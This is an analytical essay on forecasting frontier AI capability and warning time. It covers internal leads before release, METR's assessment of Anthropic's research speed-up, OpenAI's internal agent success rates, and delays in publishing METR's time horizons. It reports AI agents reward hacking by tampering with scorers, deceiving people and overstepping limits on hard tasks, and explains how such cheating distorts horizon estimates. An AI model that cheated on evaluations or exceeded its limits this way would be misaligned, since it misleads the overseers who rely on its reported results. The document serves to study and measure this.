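The table supports a six-month lead for GPT-4, and perhaps for o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but not as a rule for models released since 2025. None of these newer models has a documented lead that long, and GPT-5.5 is a counterexample if the March date is correct. Shlegeris's view fits this change, but most of the recent evidence can't confirm it, because gaps of 11 days or four weeks are only minimums. One to three months seems a reasonable working assumption for released models, though the upper end is a judgement, since little in the public record would rule out a somewhat longer lead.

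Shlegeris expects the lead to shrink for now and then perhaps to grow. If a company's AIs sped up its research enough to put it clearly ahead, it would have less need to release them. Of the 20 researchers in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* who clearly answered the question, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and a fifth expected public release. Several of the others thought it would depend on the company. This is a small group's guess about the future, but it shows that Shlegeris isn't the only one who thinks companies might hold such models back.

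In 2026, OpenAI delayed Astra because of the model's cyber capabilities and shelved GPT-6.1 because it was less reliable at respecting limits. Neither case suggests that OpenAI was so far ahead that it no longer needed to sell its best model. It had planned to launch GPT-6.1 only a month or so after Astra, which looks more like the competitive pressure Shlegeris describes. Even under that pressure, safety problems can lengthen the time before release. A model that passes its tests may come out within weeks, while a stronger one that fails them stays inside the company for an unknown time. An average over released models leaves out the models held back this way, which are the most likely to be the true frontier.

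A shorter lead than GPT-4's doesn't necessarily mean a smaller gap in capability, because task horizons now double faster. A 3.6-month lead at the recent pace produces the same gap as a seven-month lead at the old pace.

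## What data from inside the companies show

METR published its assessment of Anthropic on 5 November 2026, and OpenAI published success rates for AI agents on its researchers' own tasks later that month. The Anthropic data suggest that models have recently improved faster than the public charts show, but the OpenAI data suggest that published horizons overstate what agents accomplish in everyday research.

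### METR's access to Anthropic

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about 15 interviews and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models. The blogger thezvi quotes METR's list of other material, which includes records of training compute, gains in algorithmic efficiency, headcount, spending on agents and internal surveys.

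Anthropic withheld from METR a few items it considered too sensitive. Midway through, it also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work.

METR's full report ran to about 100 pages. Anthropic could remove anything non-public from the published version, and METR could disclose only that material had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. The cuts covered key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued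 that the causes of the speed-up are commercially sensitive and that publishing them would show other developers how to go faster. He accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. Even full publication might have left readers uncertain, because METR found several plausible interpretations of much of the redacted evidence.

The assessment covers three models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. All three were still unreleased when METR published. By then, Model 2 had been complete for more than three months and Model 3 for at least five weeks.

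A company can hold a model back for a long time without having a large lead in capability. dprkay (2026) points out in *dprkay's Shortform* that on METR's chart, Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 share dates with public models and score only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher. At the recent pace, that is about three weeks of progress. dprkay infers from the shared dates that each pair is two versions of the same pretrained model. If so, Anthropic can keep Model 2 internal indefinitely while its customers use a model that is almost as good. However, the scores have wide error bars, and dprkay names no public counterpart for Model 4, which scored very well.

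### Growth on Anthropic's index

The scores come from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Both indices combine a model's results on many benchmarks into one number. Anthropic includes internal benchmarks, so AECI and ECI scores aren't directly comparable. Each index can still show whether growth has sped up.

METR found that AECI scores for Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

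Earlier estimates were lower. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before METR's report, gave a speed-up of at least 1.5. The card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave about 1.7. According to Infobae, METR explains the difference by saying that it also had data from newer, unreleased models.

Anthropic's public documents also lagged behind its private ones. In August it told the public that AI was making its research much faster, though not yet by a factor of two. The private version of the same report put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. It concluded that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration, according to the news report *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown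 calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the company's models of 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but thinks they may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outsiders learned this in November, more than three months after those models existed.

### One jump or a lasting change

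Anthropic's public models alone are also consistent with a single jump followed by progress at the earlier pace. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, the company fitted a trend line to its earlier frontier models, which had gained 13.6 AECI points a year. Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that line. Opus 4.7, announced nine days later, was only 1.0 point above it, within the margin of error. Mythos is reportedly a larger class of model than Opus, so its size may explain the jump.

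A single jump can look like faster growth for quite a while. Suppose that scores normally rise by 15 points a year and that one model adds a jump of 6 points:

| Time measured, including the jump | Rise without the jump | Rise with the jump | Apparent speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 7.5 points | 13.5 points | 1.8 times |
| 1 year | 15 points | 21 points | 1.4 times |
| 2 years | 30 points | 36 points | 1.2 times |

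The apparent speed-up from a one-off jump shrinks as time passes, so if Mythos had been one, adding newer models should have lowered the estimate. Instead, it rose from about 1.7 to 1.9. Those newer models were internal, so an observer with only the public scores couldn't have seen this.

A mixture of the two remains possible. dprkay had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's chart and found that the points also fit a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. The factor is 1.69 if the faster slope starts ten weeks after the early version of Mythos, to give staff time to benefit from it. Both factors are imprecise because the redrawn lines are based on a few points with large errors. dprkay guesses that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old pace for much of 2026 and has only recently reached 2 times.

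Warning time depends on whether the gain is a one-time jump or a lasting increase in pace. At 15 points a year, a 6-point jump brings every later date forward by about five months, whereas a lasting doubling of the pace halves the remaining time.

### Whether other companies sped up too

When METR included models from all developers, growth since October 2025 was only 1.4 times the earlier rate. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later rise. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the rivals' scores would overstate their ability and the comparison would understate real progress. METR's alternative analyses of the index gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, so the result also depends on the method.

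In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, written after METR's report, the blogger nostalgebraist proposes that Anthropic went through a change OpenAI had gone through earlier. The best ECI score began rising roughly twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Most of that acceleration came from OpenAI, and Anthropic's models showed none at the time. Anthropic's progress sped up by about as much in late 2025, which is visible in ordinary ECI scores without any internal data. If Anthropic sped up because it later adopted the same kind of training at scale, each company has sped up once and the industry's pace hasn't doubled twice.

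This would help explain why METR's figure for all developers is lower, and it fits OpenAI's own numbers. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's internal version of ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, against Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is 17% higher, far from double, and the two figures cover different periods and come from different versions of the index. Epoch AI's period begins after the 2024 break, so both rates include the effect of reasoning models. But OpenAI's figure is an average over more than a year and could hide a faster pace in the last few months.

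| Comparison | Growth relative to the reference rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, including the newest unreleased ones (METR) | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models without the newest ones (Haiku 5.5 system card) | About 1.7 times |
| Jump at Mythos plus a steeper slope (dprkay) | 1.63 to 1.69 times after the jump |
| Models from all developers (METR) | 1.4 times |
| OpenAI since August 2025, against Epoch AI's trend since late 2024 | 1.17 times |

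METR attributes perhaps 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration to the use of AI in research, though it is very uncertain. It is confident that training compute didn't start growing faster, but it thinks causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025, which is consistent with nostalgebraist's explanation of how the acceleration began. Staff reported being about 12 times as productive with the best internal model. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence because they came from quick polls and one person's gain doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount.

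If a change in training methods caused the faster growth at Anthropic, growth might stay roughly steady at the new rate, as it did after OpenAI's break. If AI research assistants caused it, each better model could speed up work on the next one, and the doubling time would keep falling. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it isn't confident of this because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

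### From index points to task horizons

AECI is not a task horizon. Its points have no unit of human working time, so any translation relies on models that have both an index score and a measured horizon. Among those models, about five ECI points went with each doubling of the 80% horizon, a rule of thumb that Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, describes. At that exchange rate a tenfold rise in the horizon takes 3.3 doublings, or about 17 points:

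| Index growth | Doubling time of the 80% horizon | Time for a tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|
| 14 points a year (Epoch AI) | 4.3 months | 14 months |
| 16.4 points a year (OpenAI) | 3.7 months | 12 months |
| 29 points a year (Anthropic, as dprkay reads METR's chart) | 2.1 months | 7 months |

If the leading company is improving at Anthropic's recent rate, an observer who uses the public trend would therefore overestimate the time to a tenfold rise by about seven months. That is longer than the one to three months that companies typically keep a model internal before releasing it.

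The last row is the least reliable. Its conversion rate between points and doublings comes from ECI, and an AECI point may not represent the same gain in horizon. The rate also depends on the choice of horizon. Epoch AI's 14 points a year works out to 4.2 points per doubling if the 50% horizon doubles every 3.6 months, or 3.4 with METR's doubling time of 89 days. At those rates, 29 points a year would mean a doubling every 1.4 to 1.7 months.

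The translation also loses information about how steeply a model's success falls as tasks get longer, so a single index score can't distinguish a model that is reliable on short tasks from one that sometimes finishes long ones. The rule is untested at the top of the range, too. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used AECI to estimate that the most powerful models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours, well beyond the range METR's older task suite can check.

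AECI's benchmarks consist mostly of tasks with easily verified answers, on which progress may be faster than elsewhere. Anthropic's models are also close to the maximum score on more and more of these benchmarks. METR also suspects that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, which would inflate the 1.9 figure. But it saw signs that AECI has sometimes risen more slowly than the models' effect on real work.

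### OpenAI's agents on real research tasks

OpenAI's data come closer to measuring work directly. The company looked at tasks that its researchers gave to coding agents and grouped them by how long a person would need. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reported these success rates for agents working on their own:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
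| Tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | About 50 minutes | About 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

The last two rows are estimates from fitting the type of curve METR uses to each month's two success rates, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle of the two ranges. Such a curve always fits two points exactly, so the fit doesn't show whether the curve is right. The 80% values also lie far below the shortest tasks in the table. The 50% values need much less extrapolation, and they imply a doubling about every five months.

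Success depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor a training run, but only 35% of requests to launch one and 25% of requests to write code for the systems that run finished models. Among broader categories, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* lists 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. A single horizon averages over all of these, so it changes with the mix of tasks. OpenAI warns that staff may have changed what they delegate as the models improved, so part of the rise since March may come from easier or better-chosen requests.

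Measuring success was also difficult. In September, OpenAI published an earlier post with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026). For that post, an AI agent judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out cases where the outcome was uncertain. Over half of the successful tasks of 4 to 8 hours had needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI revised its method before November, so the September and November figures are hard to combine into one series.

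### Do published horizons overstate real ability?

Ramez Naam's objection to METR's chart rests largely on these data. He calculates that the 80% horizon, the length of task on which agents succeed 80% of the time, is only about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, which published similar data with its Gemini Argon model. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward correction for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools. Estimates of this horizon based on ECI scores are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. He also says that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

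Both measurements could be right despite this gap, because they measure different things. METR times people who are new to a project, and Naam accepts that a specialist might need as little as a tenth of the time. The same job could then count as ten hours on METR's scale and one hour inside OpenAI. Even a factor of ten, the top of the range, would leave a gap of 3.3 times for OpenAI and 4.1 times for Google, and Naam is right that this still needs explaining.

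Missing context probably explains some of the rest. METR's tasks are self-contained, but a researcher's request may depend on earlier conversations, unwritten habits or a colleague's half-finished code, and someone has to decide whether the result is good enough. An agent without this background can fail at a short task that it would complete with full instructions. This limits its usefulness, but better access to a company's files and messages could remove part of the limit without any improvement in the model.

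The results also depend heavily on the success rate chosen. At 50%, OpenAI's October figures imply a horizon of about 2.2 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had a published 50% horizon of about 12 hours in February, 5.4 times as long. This is a loose comparison between different companies' models in different months, but a 5.4-fold gap is much less striking than a 33-fold one. On the rough estimates above, the 50% horizon more than doubled between March and October while the 80% horizon barely moved, so agents got better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones. Naam's evidence of slow growth is therefore stronger for work that needs reliability than for dangers in which an agent can try many times and needs to succeed only once.

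How much this changes the warning time depends on the scale used to set the threshold horizon. At 3.6 months per doubling, a factor of 33 equals about 18 months of progress, more than any internal lead in the public record. Someone who fears the automation of AI research and sets the threshold in hours of real research work at 80% success could add much of that time to the forecast, provided the gap stays the same. The adjustment doesn't apply to a threshold set on METR's own scale, because the published horizon already refers to the same kind of task.

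## Evaluation queues and publication delay

After a model is released, outsiders still have to wait for its horizon to be published. For the eight models that METR added to its chart between December 2025 and May 2026, this delay ranged from 15 to 77 days, with a median of about 34. Several other strong models from the spring of 2026 still had no published horizon in September, so the typical wait was longer than this median.

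### What METR does with a new model

METR first has to arrange access to the model. For an unreleased model, it has to set up access controls and deal with unfamiliar behaviour in the API, the interface through which programs use the model. For an open model, which anyone can download and run, it has to find a hosting company that runs the model correctly and keeps none of the data, because METR's tasks are private and could end up in the training data of later models if they leaked.

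METR staff then try the model on a small set of development tasks. They choose a scaffold, such as ReAct (a simple loop of reasoning and acting), Triframe, or the AI companies' own coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. A poor choice can make the published horizon too low. Staff also fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. The development tasks are separate from the test tasks, so METR doesn't tune its setup to the test.

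In the main test, METR runs the model six times on each task, about 1,000 runs in all, with limits on time and on tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes. METR used to make about eight runs per task, mostly with a single scaffold, according to Epoch AI's page *METR Time Horizons*. Eight runs on each of the 170 tasks in TH1 come to 1,360, and six on each of the 228 tasks in TH1.1 come to 1,368, so fewer repeats have offset the growth of the suite. The runs should take about a day, but METR often has to restart them because its software breaks or a task needs fixing.

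After the runs finish, METR checks them for reward hacking, in which a model earns a passing score by cheating, for example by tampering with the program that scores it. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual inspection to find suspicious runs, then several people review those runs and settle the final scores. Staff also check whether the model had enough tokens, because a failure at the limit may be poor evidence of its ability. The review is probably the hardest step to speed up, since it needs human attention and takes longer the more a model cheats. An AI review of GPT-5's reasoning detected many instances of cheating, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025).

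METR estimates that the whole process takes at least one to two weeks. Before releasing Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, Anthropic gave METR API access to the model for ten business days, which would barely have covered a horizon evaluation even if nothing had broken. METR (2026) ran a narrower, preliminary evaluation instead, with five tasks. One was a low-budget contest in training a small language model quickly, and another tested how well the model judges conceptual arguments. METR wanted to find out whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up Anthropic's research, or whether AI had already done so during the model's development.

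### From release to publication

The table compares the dates in the update log on METR's chart page with the commonly cited release dates, which can differ by a day between time zones. In the last column, "inferred" means that METR could hardly have finished in time without early access. A dash means that the dates don't suggest early access.

| Model | Public release | Date in METR's log | Delay in days | METR had it before release |
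|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 4 April 2025 | 39 | – |
| o3 and o4-mini | 16 April 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 0 | Inferred |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 July 2025 | 11 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and gpt-oss-120b | 5 August 2025 | 6 August 2025 | 1 | Unclear |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 6 August 2025 | 0 | Documented |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 September 2025 | 1 | Unclear |
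| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 19 November 2025 | 13 | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 19 November 2025 | 19 November 2025 | 0 | Inferred |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 19 December 2025 | 25 | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 3 February 2026 | 77 | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 4 February 2026 | 55 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | 20 February 2026 | 15 | – |
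| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 10 April 2026 | 36 | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 15 April 2026 | 55 | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 (announced) | 8 May 2026 | 31 | Documented, early version |

Across all 18 models, the median delay is 14 days and the range is 0 to 77. The median is 1 day for the ten models logged up to November 2025 and about 34 days for the eight logged since.

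The earlier dates are less reliable because the page went live only on 6 February 2026, so METR must have filled in the older entries afterwards. The date for GPT-5 is a day before its release, which can't be right if METR waits for models to become public, and the table counts this delay as zero. The "unclear" cases depend on the log being accurate to within a few days. Other entries are later than METR's first announcement. Its March 2025 paper already included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the delay for that model was at most 35 days. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max appears in the log twice, in November 2025 and again in February 2026, presumably because METR ran it on the new suite. Using only the second date would give a delay of 76 days instead of none.

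The log also lacks entries for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. *tdko's shortform*, a forum post, noted that METR had "finally" tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and given it a horizon of 39 minutes, compared with about 80 for Claude Opus 4. The table leaves out three of the log's entries. The one for DeepSeek-R1 is older than METR's paper on task horizons, and those for DeepSeek-V3 and the Qwen models could refer to any of several versions.

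Even so, some of the increase in delay is probably real. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 received horizon estimates within a week of METR's move to TH1.1 on 29 January 2026, which suggests that both estimates were held back for the new suite. The delay may also depend on the developer. It was 77 and 55 days for the two Google models, but 15 days or less for six of the seven OpenAI models logged up to February 2026. Early access would explain some of this difference, but two Google models are too few to be sure.

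At the recent pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, the best public horizon grows 1.24-fold during the median wait of 34 days and 1.63-fold during the longest wait of 77 days. The developer's next model may also be out, or nearly out, by then. GPT-5.2's horizon appeared one day before OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex, and Gemini 3 Pro's appeared 16 days before Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Why METR waits for the release

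METR publishes a horizon estimate only once the model is public and METR considers the estimate defensible, and either condition can delay publication. METR received a first version of GPT-5 four weeks before launch and published on launch day, so the release date determined when outsiders saw the result. METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 but added it to the chart only on 8 May, a month after Anthropic had announced the model. The same update introduced the warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, so METR probably needed the extra time to find a defensible estimate. Anthropic had no plans for a general release of Mythos, so METR evidently counts a model as public once its developer has announced it.

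Information can be weeks old even when the publication delay is zero. The four weeks METR spent with GPT-5 are already counted in the internal lead, so an observer who subtracts that lead from the warning time shouldn't subtract them again. METR's rule against publishing a horizon before a model's release probably helps it get early access, since a company would hesitate to share an unreleased model if the results might come out first. But the rule also means METR can't publish a horizon for Anthropic's Model 2 while the model remains unreleased, however heavily staff use it.

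The time from access to publication varies more than the time from release:

| Evaluation | Access begins | Results published | Time from access | Time from release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute, Claude Opus 4.5 | 13 November 2025 | 24 November 2025 | 11 days | 0 days |
| METR, Claude Opus 5.5 (no horizon) | Ten business days of access before release | 22 September 2026 | About two weeks or more | 0 days |
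| METR, GPT-5 | 10 July 2025 | 7 August 2025 | 28 days | 0 days |
| METR, Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | 8 May 2026 | At least 38 days | 31 days |
| METR, research at Anthropic | 12 August 2026 | 5 November 2026 | 85 days | Newest models unreleased |

The first row is based on the assumption that the institute's findings were published in Anthropic's system card on the day of release. If so, the institute took less than half as long as METR did with GPT-5. This is weak evidence of how efficiently either of them works, because the company decides when testing can start and when the model is released. Publishing in a system card also lets the company influence the text. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary on Opus 5.5, although METR approved the final version.

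METR's assessment of research at Anthropic shows that METR can report on unreleased models just a week after the work ended, though with heavy redactions.

Epoch AI can be faster because it doesn't need to run its own long agent evaluation for every result in its index. It had a score for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the month the model was released. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee puts Astra at 166 points, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. Astra leads because of its mathematics results. On software benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 is ahead by 167 to 164. METR's tasks come largely from software engineering, so an observer who estimates a missing horizon from the overall index could pick the wrong model as the frontier.

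### Models that never get a horizon

Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 were still on METR's list of models without horizon estimates on 2 September 2026, four and a half months after the release of Opus 4.7. The log had no additions after 8 May.

Leaving out models that have not yet been measured makes the delay look too short, because the median then counts only waits that have ended. All three of these models had already waited longer than 55 days. Adding them to the eight models logged since December 2025 raises the median from about 34 days to 55. Counting the models released over the summer would probably raise it further. A chart by the writer Dror Poleg, based on METR's results file for 26 models, is expected to be updated monthly, but its latest point is from April 2026.

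METR sometimes has access to a model but has no published horizon for it. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test in which METR gave six models up to $10,000 per run to speed up the training of a small language model. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were noise. METR used the results to estimate an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI and a person get the same improvement, and the estimates ranged from $0 to $3,300. METR therefore had working access to GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, but neither has an entry in the September log.

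How METR chooses which models to measure could also bias the trend. *How to game the METR plot* overstates this selection when it claims that METR adds only models it expects to push the frontier. METR's 39-minute horizon for Gemini 2.5 Pro was less than half of o3's, the log includes several open models that were not at the frontier, and METR tests some models for research or out of curiosity. The post also argues that this selection, the logistic curve and developers' efforts to improve on similar tasks together produce steady exponential growth almost automatically. But the doubling time depends on how many months pass before a model solves the next few tasks, and a logistic curve cannot determine that.

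The effect of a missing model depends on whether it would have set a record. Leaving out a weak model doesn't change the trend line through the best models, though it can raise an average over all models. Opus 4.7 scored below Mythos on Anthropic's index, so its absence probably made little difference once METR had measured Mythos. If the missing model is the best one available, the chart understates the public frontier until METR measures it or a comparable successor.

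OpenAI seems to have replaced GPT-6 Astra before METR published its task horizon. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that METR's update of 20 November found Astra able to finish tasks of about a work week. If this second-hand account is right, METR published the estimate 78 days after Astra's release began on 3 September, one day longer than the wait for Gemini 3 Pro. OpenAI had launched GPT-6.2 Astra three days earlier, on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). The company reported that the new model scored 5.2 points higher than its predecessor on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost.

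## When the task suite runs out of hard tasks

On 8 May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a 50% horizon of "at least 16 hours", which was as far as its TH1.1 task suite could measure. METR didn't publish results from a harder suite, TH2, until 20 November, 196 days later. Developers released several stronger models in between, and TH1.1 couldn't give a reliable horizon for the best of them.

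### Why a horizon needs failures

The 50% horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, so METR needs both shorter and longer tasks to estimate it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of the one-to-two-hour tasks in METR's first suite, but its horizon was only 59 minutes because it failed every two-to-four-hour task, of which the suite had only about six.

When a model rarely fails, very different horizons fit its results almost equally well. If it passes every task, a longer horizon always fits better than a shorter one, and the results give only a lower bound. TH1.1 comes close to this point at 16 hours. As The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports, only five of its 228 tasks are that long or longer. The table shows how models of different ability would do on five 16-hour tasks, using the slope from the invented example at the start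 (β = 0.62):

| True 50% horizon | Chance of success on a 16-hour task | Expected passes out of five |
|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 50% | 2.5 |
| 32 hours | 65% | 3.3 |
| 64 hours | 78% | 3.9 |
| 128 hours | 87% | 4.3 |

Doubling the horizon from 32 to 64 hours adds an average of 0.6 passes, while chance typically moves the count by about one. Repeated runs help only a little, because a model often passes or fails the same task every time. The suite's 26 tasks of 8 to 16 hours are more informative, because the same doubling would add almost three passes there, while chance typically moves the count by about two. But this depends on the assumed shape of the curve and on human completion times, most of which METR had to estimate.

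The choice of statistical method also matters more near the ceiling. METR (2026) describes a mistake in regularisation, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve away from extreme values. Correcting it lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%, equivalent to about 1.2 months of progress if horizons double every 3.6 months. The estimates for older models changed less, as one would expect, since a penalty has the most influence where the data constrain the curve least.

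### What "at least 16 hours" means

METR doesn't give precise time-horizon estimates above 16 hours. The 95% interval for Mythos runs from 8.5 to 55 hours, so its horizon could be shorter than the stated "at least 16 hours."

In the earlier example, with a threshold horizon of 160 hours and a doubling time of 3.6 months, a 16-hour horizon gives 12.0 months of apparent warning. The low end of the Mythos interval gives 15.2 months, and the high end gives 5.5 months.

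The upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 times its lower end, compared with 6.5 times for Mythos. The smaller ratio doesn't make the Mythos figure more trustworthy, because no interval can show how a model would have done on long tasks that the suite doesn't contain. METR's David Rein had already warned about the Opus figure, in a comment that Lee quotes: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

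METR believes that TH1.1 could still distinguish a much more capable model from the best publicly known ones, so a sudden leap would probably have been visible. A gradual climb from 20 hours to 160 would have been much harder to see, because METR would have reported both as more than 16 hours. Anyone with a 160-hour threshold could not have relied on the chart to show when a model crossed it.

The ceiling also made forecasts hard to check. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gives a METR staff member's January 2026 prediction that the best horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours. TH1.1 is unreliable across nearly all of that range.

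### Is there room left at stricter success rates?

After the Mythos result, the forecaster Peter Wildeford worried that the model had "broken" the graph. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, replies that this is true only at 50% success. He argues that the same tasks leave plenty of headroom at 80%, and more at 95%. He adds that unreliability is the main weakness of generative AI, so a 50% standard misses what matters most.

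Marcus is right that the task suite could still measure 80% horizons. Naam puts Mythos's 80% horizon at 4 hours, and TH1.1 has many tasks longer than that. If the 50% horizon was 16 hours, the curve through both points gives a 95% horizon of about 50 minutes. METR could therefore have kept tracking progress at these higher success rates after May.

But that room doesn't last long. At 3.6 months per doubling, a 4-hour horizon reaches 16 hours in 7.2 months, which would be mid-November 2026 counting from Anthropic's announcement of Mythos. A 95% horizon would last longer, but it is more sensitive to faulty tasks. If one task in twenty has a broken scoring program, even a perfect model scores only 95%. The stricter success rates also matter less for dangers where a single success is enough.

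### Three horizons for one model

In June 2026, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and estimated its horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the model had cheated. Presumably, the lowest estimate counts those runs as failures, the middle one excludes them, and the highest counts them as successes. METR considered none of the three robust.

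Scoring a run as a failure because the model cheated can make the horizon too low, since the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Scoring it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving the run out makes the model look more capable if it cheats mostly on the tasks it finds hardest, because the remaining runs skew toward easier tasks.

Cheating seems to be common on hard tasks. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish such tasks or appear to finish them. Because the suite has so few long tasks, decisions about a few suspicious runs can change the whole estimate. At 3.6 months per doubling, the gap between 11.3 and 71 hours equals 9.5 months of progress, and the gap between 11.3 and 270 hours equals 16.5 months. Even the lowest value, though below 16 hours, is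 unreliable. Taken literally, it would put Sol slightly behind Claude Opus 4.6, which came out almost five months before the evaluation.

Longer tasks would only partly narrow the range. They would show more clearly how long a task a model can complete without cheating, but METR would still have to decide how to score a model that cheats.

### What readers could know between May and November

METR probably added no new record to its chart during the 196 days. Its update log had no additions in the first 117 days, up to 2 September, and METR had not plotted the figures for Sol by then. The other 79 days are less certain, but the copy of METR's chart in Naam's essay, which he seems to have published on the day of the November update, still ends with Mythos. METR could have added a weaker model without changing the end of that chart.

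METR's first Frontier Risk Report, published in May, provided other evidence. For the report, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It found that agents could finish software projects that take experts days or weeks, provided progress was easy to check, but did much worse on challenges that required strategic judgement, stealth or anticipating an adversary. Some of this evidence came from MirrorCode, a benchmark by METR and Epoch AI in which an agent has to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. Agents completed some MirrorCode tasks that would take a person weeks.

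Readers of the risk report could therefore tell that AI had far exceeded 16 hours on at least one kind of work. But completing some tasks of a given length doesn't establish a 50% horizon at that length. Rewriting an existing program also suits AI unusually well, because the original shows exactly what the new version should do.

A reader could also extend the old trend from 16 hours. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra 149 days after Anthropic announced Mythos, so the TH1.1 doubling times of 131 and 89 days predict a horizon of 35 to 51 hours at Astra's release. Benjamin Todd derived a similar estimate, 30 to 40 hours, from Anthropic's index. When METR published TH2, Astra's result was about a work week, or roughly 40 hours, according to Faisal's second-hand account.

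If that account is right, extrapolation worked well through the gap. But the agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the starting point was so uncertain. Across the full Mythos interval, the same calculation gives anything from 19 to 176 hours. If progress had sped up or slowed down in June, the chart couldn't have shown it before November.

### Why harder tasks take so long to make

METR (2026) notes in a February progress report that most of the tasks used to estimate the original horizons took contractors eight hours or less. METR had to build new tasks to measure stronger models, and longer tasks take more work to build.

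The task designer first has to find a project that takes an expert days but needs no outside help, then write instructions that are clear on every important point. A misunderstanding that wastes ten minutes in a one-hour task can waste several days in a longer one.

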